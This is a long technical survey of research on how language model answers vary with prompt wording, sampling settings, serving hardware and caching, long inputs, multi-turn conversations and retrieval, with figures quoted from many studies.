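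Human graders also found that individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with one model per benchmark. All 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. On the hardest benchmark, GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. Changing the template can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. This may not matter to an operator who cares only about the overall failure rate, but it matters to a user who gets a wrong answer.

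Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding, so their objection may not apply to Brittlebench. The models tested there wrote out their answers, and a program extracted the option letter from between two tags. This method avoids probability scoring but still depends on the model following the required format.

The objection seems to apply to padding. The largest drop in the table occurred when Romanou and colleagues added quotation marks to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the program could read.

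The evidence that typos reduce accuracy is stronger. A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded questions whose answers the program could not read, and typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, these changes lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points respectively, so unreadable answers may account for part of that loss. The comparison is rough, however, because the two analyses seem to weight the benchmarks differently.

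Scoring therefore seems to explain much of the effect of templates and padding on average accuracy, but not all of the effect of damaged words.

Unstable individual answers also limit how much an operator can gain by searching for one good prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) studied four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. The interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions. Sadrieh also trained models on several phrasings at once, using a method that resolves conflicts between the weight updates from different phrasings. This nearly halved the variance on individual questions in fully fine-tuned models with little loss of accuracy, so sensitivity to wording depends partly on training.

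### Tests of newer models

Typos also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered 10% of the words in each prompt by replacing one character with that of a neighbouring key. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With high reasoning effort, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, so the larger drop with reasoning is uncertain. In Brittlebench, by contrast, asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its performance drop from 2.8 points to 2.4.

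Zhu and colleagues trace much of the damage to the way software splits text into tokens. A misspelled word often breaks into unusual fragments, which give the model less useful information and draw its attention away from other words. Adding "um" or "you know", which lengthens a prompt without breaking any words, barely affected the four smaller open models in the main experiment. Spell-checking did not reliably help. For Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered some of the lost accuracy when the typos came from hitting the wrong keys, but lowered accuracy further when they came from swapping letters.

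Some of these typos changed the question. If a typo turns 14 apples into 15, a model that calculates correctly from 15 is marked wrong. Among GSM8K problems that the four open models had originally solved, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. But altered numbers can't explain all the errors. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge that relies much less on exact numbers, wrong-key typos lowered Gemma 2's accuracy from 84.3% to 67.3%.

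*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants, keeping every number the same, and tested four models on them, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and changes of format well. But all four fell below 80% of their original accuracy when the prompt included sufficiently forceful conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the task. Conflicting instructions are a harder test than rewording because the model must also decide which instruction to follow.

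*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that random changes lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, although the drop was not statistically significant in one. The loss was 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Polite wording did not improve accuracy in most of the models.

The format of worked examples can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt that included examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% on all five. On one task, a simpler prompt without examples raised GPT-5.4's score to 92.9%. The standard prompt may also explain its low scores on the other four tasks, but the paper leaves that open.

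### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Researchers can also leave a request unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence before it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models of up to 22 billion weights. In one example, a mechanic tells a customer that BLANK has finished the repair, and the model must fill the blank with "he" or "she". The preceding sentence mentions "her" car or "his" car, meaning the customer's, so it gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

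All five models nevertheless became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic after a sentence that used a feminine pronoun for the customer. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" had much smaller effects in most models. The researchers collected at least 200 valid answers per setting, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the results.

A model might simply tend to repeat the last pronoun it read. To look for a more complicated dependence, Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of sentences in both orders. They coded the two pronouns, X₁ and X₂, as +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and calculated

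ΔC = |⟨X₁X₂⟩ₐ − ⟨X₁X₂⟩ᵦ| − (|⟨X₁⟩ₐ − ⟨X₁⟩ᵦ| + |⟨X₂⟩ₐ − ⟨X₂⟩ᵦ|)

where the angle brackets are averages and the subscripts a and β mark the two orders. The first part measures how much the relationship between the pronouns changes with the order. The part in parentheses subtracts the change in each pronoun's own average, including any steady tendency to repeat. A positive result means that some dependence remains after this subtraction. It was positive for 19% of the 180 sentence pairs in Qwen 2.5 7B and for 52% in Microsoft's Phi-4, with the other three models in between.

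These percentages measure a failure of robustness rather than an error rate, since either pronoun is acceptable for the mechanic. They also depend on details of the test, such as the order of the options. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the dependence when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine option came first. Some of the effect may also come from misreading. When asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models answered correctly only 45% to 74% of the time.

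## Experiments that repeat the same request

Language models often give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the software picks tokens partly at random. Other differences remain at a temperature of zero because of the way the serving stack does its arithmetic. Researchers study both kinds by sending the same request many times and comparing the outputs. Some count only differences in text, but the failure rate depends on how often a right answer becomes a wrong one, which is usually much rarer than a change in the text.

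### How temperature and top-p affect accuracy

In most recent experiments, changing the temperature has had a large effect on consistency but little effect on average accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 8 billion weights that forecasts news events. They asked it 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed roughly 1.6. Meanwhile, the share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%.

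Models that grade other work show a similar pattern. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a model that picked the best of four responses was right 71% to 73% of the time at every temperature from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors in marking structured physics questions barely changed between temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). *LLM4Trust* (2026), which ran each task five times, found that outputs differed more at higher temperatures but that temperature had no clear correlation with accuracy.

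The largest of these experiments did find a small advantage for a temperature of zero. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, asked 35 open models questions about long documents at four temperatures, with eight runs each. Zero gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Chance would put it first in about a quarter of cases, so the advantage is probably real. But with documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was only about 2 points.

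Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature of zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 combinations, nearly twice the number expected by chance with four settings, which suggests that it reduces fabrication slightly if it has any effect. Roig argues that zero can increase fabrication for most models, because one of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest rate in the other 48 combinations, but chance alone would have favoured them in about 68.

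Another common setting, top-p, limits which tokens the software may pick. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token and raises the others to about 0.74 and 0.26. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested four top-p values at each of five temperatures and found no consistent effect of top-p on how similar a model's stories were to one another. This test did not measure correctness.

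The effect of temperature also depends on training. In the same experiment, the sampling settings had much effect only on a model fine-tuned on example answers, whose self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), two instruction-tuned models had nearly the same accuracy from run to run even at a temperature of 1, while OLMoE-7B, a base model without that training, became less accurate and less consistent.

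### Why repeatable answers can still be wrong

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. At a temperature of 1, a model has a 70% chance of being right on each question in one half of the test and a 30% chance on each question in the other half. Its average accuracy is 50%, and two runs disagree on about 42% of questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets the first half right and the second half wrong. Its accuracy is still 50%, but the runs now agree on every question.

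*GYROval* (2026) recounts Miller's warning that zero temperature can make a benchmark less precise. Suppose the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging many sampled answers to each question gives scores with a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, every question scores either 0 or 1, so the variance is 1/4, and repeating the test can't reduce it.

Randomness is also useful when an operator combines several answers. In the judging experiment, combining eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at a temperature of 0, and from 71.7% to 81.5% at a temperature of 1. The gain at 0 shows that the calls differed even at that setting.

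A temperature of zero has another drawback with long documents. Roig found that with contexts of 128,000 tokens or more, models repeated themselves endlessly up to 48 times as often at a temperature of zero as at 1. Once a model has repeated a phrase, more repetition may be the most probable continuation, and at zero the software always picks the most probable continuation.

Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, perhaps partly because they write very long outputs, which could fall into loops. Another plausible reason is that developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning on sampled text, so changing the temperature would depart from the training conditions. *M-GATE* (2026) found that some reasoning models reject a temperature of zero. Others accept the setting but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that DeepSeek states in its documentation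 that temperature and top-p have no effect on its reasoning model. When the researcher sent that model the same problem twice with the temperature nominally at zero, it gave the same correct answer both times but derived it differently.

### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Anthropic warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero. The best-known explanation, from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), begins with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

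Scoring each token requires a huge number of sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many cores. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results. Batch size therefore affects the order of the additions.

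Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same outputs, but a user cannot see or control the other requests. Differences in batch size change the token scores only very slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a single changed token can change the rest of the answer.

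Horace He points out that the calculations a language model normally uses do not depend on the order in which the GPU's cores finish their work. Many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order for different answers to the same request. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. He did not check the rest of the responses for errors, so the experiment does not measure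 how often their accuracy varied.

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds with the fix, 55 with an earlier version of it, and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode later built on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Such a mode makes errors easier to reproduce without making them less likely.

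### Number formats and long reasoning

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured whether answers were correct as well as whether their text varied. They ran four small open models at a temperature of zero with all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16, which is commonly used to serve models, stores 7 bits of a number's fraction. FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23, so FP32 rounds far less.

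The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and AIME'24 has 30 harder problems from a competition.

| Number format | MATH500 problems with different texts | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 1.0 points | 9.2 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | 1.1 points | 5.7 points |
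| FP32 | 5.8% | 0.1 points | 0 |

With BF16, almost every MATH500 problem received more than one distinct response across runs, but accuracy typically varied by only about five problems in 500. More answers than that may have switched between right and wrong, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure.

The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. If answers changed equally often on MATH500 and AIME'24, the smaller number of problems on AIME'24 would by itself make the standard deviation about four times as large, or roughly 4 points. Harder problems may explain the rest, but the other reasoning model's results don't support this. Its standard deviation rose from 1.6 points on MATH500 to 4.6 on AIME'24, less than the difference in test size would predict.

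Reasoning models seem more sensitive to rounding, because they write more and often have nearly tied tokens. In one example, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. With BF16, the length of the reasoning model's answers to a MATH500 problem had an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens across set-ups, compared with 53 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These differences in length affect cost and waiting time even when the final answer stays the same.

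Using FP32 throughout doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of problems produced different texts. Someone who only wants to measure average accuracy can instead sample many answers. At a temperature of 0.7 with BF16, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's AIME score across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 with 64.

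Changing hardware may make little difference to average accuracy. Roig found an average gap of 0.6 points between NVIDIA and AMD processors across seven models run at a temperature of zero. The main exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which fabricated answers to 14.4% of the relevant questions on AMD hardware and 6.4% on NVIDIA's. Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software caused this larger gap.

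*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested the effect of serving software by running the same five open models on several serving programs and four benchmarks. Changing only the program moved scores by as much as 16.6 points, although this maximum gives little indication of the typical effect. Bugs can also make answers worse, as Anthropic's sampling bugs did in 2025.

### Reused computation and quantized weights

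Servers also save time through prefix caching. When two requests begin with the same text, the server reuses its results for the shared part and processes only what is new. This is particularly useful for agents, which typically send their whole history again at every step. The rounding can differ because the reused results come from calculations that grouped the tokens differently, so the answer may change even though in principle it should not.

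Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured the effect of prefix caching on repeated requests. The main test used 80 multi-step tasks in which a model used software tools, with about ten requests per task. Patodiya sent requests one at a time to exclude the effect of other users' traffic, and set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program. Turning caching on changed the course of many tasks.

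The size of the effect depended on quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, caching changed 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. That test used one order of tasks and the program's default settings. When Patodiya repeated the comparison with ten random orders and tighter controls, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%.

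To look at correctness, Patodiya also used 200 school mathematics problems, each of which needed only one request:

| Weight format | Multi-step tasks changed by caching | Maths answers with different text | Correct without caching | Correct with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% | 183 | 183 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% | 184 | 182 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 41.5% | 180 | 180 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% | 178 | 179 |

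Caching altered the text of more than 40% of the maths answers from quantized models but hardly changed the number that were correct. In a larger set of 1,300 comparisons, with a second model and more problems, only 20 answers changed between right and wrong. Caching produced the right answer in 13 of these cases and the wrong one in 7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimated effect on accuracy was a gain of 0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to 1.15).

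The first version of the scoring program had counted about four times as many changes in correctness. It accepted only the requested answer format, so it marked between 13% and 37% of the responses produced without caching as wrong for their format alone. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring error in studies of prompt wording.

The multi-step tasks provide much less evidence about correctness. The models completed between 1.2% and 18.8% of them, depending on the configuration, so there were too few successes to detect a modest change. Caching may still affect the success of stronger agents, for which a different tool call could matter more.

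*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026), an earlier study, did report a consistent effect on accuracy. It compared cached and uncached FP16 runs of three open models on school mathematics problems. The text differed in every case, and accuracy was higher with caching in eight of nine conditions. Switching to FP32 eliminated the token differences. But the nine conditions shared three models and one benchmark, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be. Patodiya found no clear direction in the accuracy changes, and the question seems open for other models and settings.

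Patodiya's experiments also help explain why quantization increases the effect. With 4-bit weights, caching changed the token at 19 of 42 positions where the two highest scores were within 0.1 of each other, and at none of 8,038 positions where the gap was more than 3. Quantization hardly changed how often the two highest scores were close, but it made caching disturb the scores more. The median change in the gap between the top two rose from 0.028 with 16-bit weights to 0.16 with 4-bit weights.

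This larger disturbance came mainly from the software that multiplied the weights. Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which left their values almost unchanged but made llama.cpp use its ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Across four task orders, the share that caching changed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The result may not apply to other serving software, because Patodiya tested quantized weights only on llama.cpp.

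Quantization can also affect accuracy directly, since it rounds the weights. In Roig's experiment, run at a temperature of zero, an 8-bit version of Qwen3-235B scored 1.3 points below the original on NVIDIA hardware and 2.0 points below it on AMD hardware. Patodiya's counts of correct maths answers also fell slightly at 4 and 3 bits, but 200 problems are too few to establish such a small difference.

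Caching can also make an answer depend on requests that the server handled earlier. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations. When Patodiya ran the same 80 tasks twice in a row with both caches on, 31 changed between runs. With the second cache off, only one did. Restoring the caches to a known state before each maths problem made every repeat match exactly, so the variation was not random. An engineer who replays a failed request may still get a different answer, because the request log doesn't include the state of the cache. Some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to agents' models may come from the server.

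Turning off the second cache removed most of this variation between runs and increased the average time per request only from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Turning off prefix caching as well raised it to 0.871 seconds. These times are for one user running a model with 7 billion weights on one consumer GPU. Patodiya did not test large hosted services, where many users' requests share the same servers.

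## Experiments that change the context: long inputs, conversations and retrieved documents

In ordinary use, a question often comes with a lot of other text, such as earlier messages, search results or a whole report. Researchers measure the effect of this text by making the input longer, splitting one request across several messages, or adding correct or misleading documents.

### Finding a fact in a long input

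In the standard test of long inputs, called a needle in a haystack, researchers hide one sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text and ask the model about it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models made the worst use of information near the middle of the input.

Newer models get almost perfect scores on the basic needle-in-a-haystack test, but its question usually shares words with the needle, which makes the needle easy to find. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on a harder version. It varied how closely the needle matched the question in meaning, and tested each combination at eight input lengths with the needle in 11 places. Only the amount of unrelated text grew with the length, so the longer versions required no more reasoning.

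Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle and the question were less similar. The models did well even on the less similar pairs when the input was short, so the pairs were not too hard. Unlike in the earlier work, the needle's position made no notable difference, though Chroma limits this finding to its own task.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drops were larger on longer inputs. Claude models were the most likely to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often. The same difficult input can therefore cause different kinds of failure, depending on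 the model's training.

The distractor results come from tests with one needle for each of two topics. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are a poor substitute for search.

### Using a fact that the model can find

A model may find the right passage and still get the answer wrong. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate failures to find information from failures to use it. They put all the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. In one run they asked the model to copy out the information and the question exactly, and in another they asked it to solve the problem.

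With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, about as often as with short inputs, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by 24.2%. The copying result doesn't rule out a failure to use the text as a cause of this drop, because a model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it while solving a problem.

A stricter test removed the filler's content. Du and colleagues masked the filler tokens, so that the model's calculations could draw only on the information and the question. The input then differed from the short version only in the number of positions between the two. Accuracy still fell:

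| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

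The inputs contained nothing distracting, so distraction can't explain these losses. Citing earlier research, Du and colleagues connect them to a bias in training toward certain positions. A model that rarely had to link passages 30,000 tokens apart during training may do it badly. If this is right, the failure comes from the combination of the weights and the input length, and better training on long texts should reduce it.

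Long inputs can lower accuracy even when the information is right next to the question, so the distance between them does not fully explain the drop. In another test, Du and colleagues placed both at the end of the input, after up to 30,000 spaces. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

The commercial models mostly lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on MMLU, and it still added every set of numbers correctly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Claude's reported accuracy on MMLU, however, fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude was probably refusing to answer or answering in a form that the scoring didn't recognize.

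Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model copied out the relevant passages, then received a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without filler from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the gain probably came from the extra step and not from the shorter input. On a harder question-answering test with 32,000 tokens of documents, GPT-4o improved from 68.4% to 72.4%. The method fails when the model leaves out a passage it needs, which is more likely with real documents than with one block of text at the start of the input.

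The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to current models. The experiments do show that a model can score well on finding facts in long inputs without scoring well on using them.

### Splitting one request across a conversation

People often explain what they want in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this reduces model performance by splitting complete instructions into several messages. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting will give three and must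 then revise its answer.

The researchers prepared 600 instructions across six kinds of task and ran each one ten times with 15 models. GPT-4o-mini played the user and decided which fact to reveal next. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of facts to reveal. The model could therefore make several attempts in the split version, which should have helped it.

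Splitting an instruction also changes its wording. To measure that effect separately, Laban and colleagues included a version with all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The results for GPT-4.1 show the pattern:

| Task | Original instruction | One list | Split across messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
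| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing data in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

With the split version, scores fell by 39% on average. The new wording explains little of this loss, because scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction across all the models. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, the loss appeared even when the researchers split the instruction into only two messages.

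Translation was an exception. When each message added two more sentences of a German document, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated about as well as when they received the whole document at once. The loss seems to occur when later information requires the model to revise its earlier work, as when a new fact about snowballs changes the whole answer. A new sentence in a document hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones.

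Unlike many real users, the simulated users always supplied every necessary fact and never changed their minds, so Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger. But a real user might notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which the simulated users did not try to do, and few real users reveal a request one small fact at a time, as the simulated users did. The 39% is best read as the result of a demanding test, not an estimate for an average conversation.

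### How much of the loss is inconsistency

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they take the scores S from the ten runs and calculate

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Unreliability here means inconsistency, so a model that fails every time has an unreliability of zero. On average, splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

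Two hypothetical models show what the measures separate. Both get every question right when they receive the full instruction, and both average 50% when it arrives in pieces:

| Results with the split instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question right in 5 of 10 runs | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the questions always right, half always wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The real models were closer to the first row, so their users have a fair chance of success if they start again.

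However, a model can fail often and still have high aptitude. On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so a model's success rate on a question could drop from 100% to 20% with no loss of aptitude. The average is the relevant measure for someone who tries once and relies on the answer.

Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversations than with single messages. With the full instruction, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. With the split version, setting it to zero for both the model and the simulated user cut unreliability only from 41.0 to 29.7. Small variations remain at a temperature of zero, and they can grow more in a conversation because each reply affects the later ones.

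### What restating the request recovers

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had asked for. One added a last message that restated the whole request. The other made every message repeat all the earlier ones. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
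| Split across messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with the whole request restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the request at the end recovered about half of the loss. An operator would find this hard to apply, because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the user's last. Repeating everything in each message avoids that problem but recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

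GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a list of all the facts was the only message and 76.6 when the same facts were restated together at the end of a conversation, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those attempts even when they were wrong. Long replies made this worse by adding more assumptions. The researchers advise users to ask the model to gather everything the user has said, then paste the result into a new conversation.

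Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how the earlier replies affected the last one. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a small gain given that splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 19 points on average.

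The average effect was small, but the effects on some tasks were large, in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores on calling software functions by 22.3 points. It lowered scores on writing code by 13.3 points, perhaps because early drafts of a program contain useful work. On tasks with right or wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though ordinary variation between runs would have caused some of these changes. In a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies still gave much better results than generating the last reply again, but Li and colleagues had chosen conversations that had gone badly.

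They also replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of 237 conversations with poor results, at least one replacement improved the score. Each conversation offered about six replies to replace, so at least one replacement could have improved the score by chance. How far a reply was from the end of the conversation hardly predicted whether removing it would help, so an operator can't just delete the oldest messages.

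Both repairs are incomplete. Restating the request leaves the old replies in the context, and deleting the replies leaves the request split across several messages. A new conversation that opens with the whole request avoids both problems, which is consistent with the high scores for the single list.

### Conversations with newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, though somewhat less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% drop as relative to the single list, while the 39% drop was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the earlier drop would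 have been about 36%.

Li and colleagues used a similar set of 627 instructions. Splitting them across several messages lowered the average score by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna when they were split, so the model with the best single-message score may not be the best one for long conversations.

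*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score, as judged by another model, fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This test is closer to real use, but it has no single-message version for comparison. The follow-up questions may be harder, so the drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

Further training can remove much of the loss caused by splitting a request across messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of this loss on school mathematics, although the smallest model became worse at requests given in a single message. One model's score on split function-calling tasks rose from 37.8 to 76.2. The loss therefore depends on what developers trained the model to do as well as on whether the request is split.

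### What retrieval adds and what conversation takes away

Retrieval, in which software searches for documents and adds them to the context, can supply facts that the weights lack. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured this benefit and how much of it remains in a conversation. They tested ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They presented each question in the same three versions that Laban and colleagues used.

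The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three of the search methods and for no search. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. For the split version, the software searched again after each message, using everything the user had said so far.

| Search method | Full question | One list | Split across messages |
|---|---|---|---|
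| None | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 |

Retrieval with the best method, HippoRAG2, more than doubled the average score. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference in scores came from the documents and how the software selected them.

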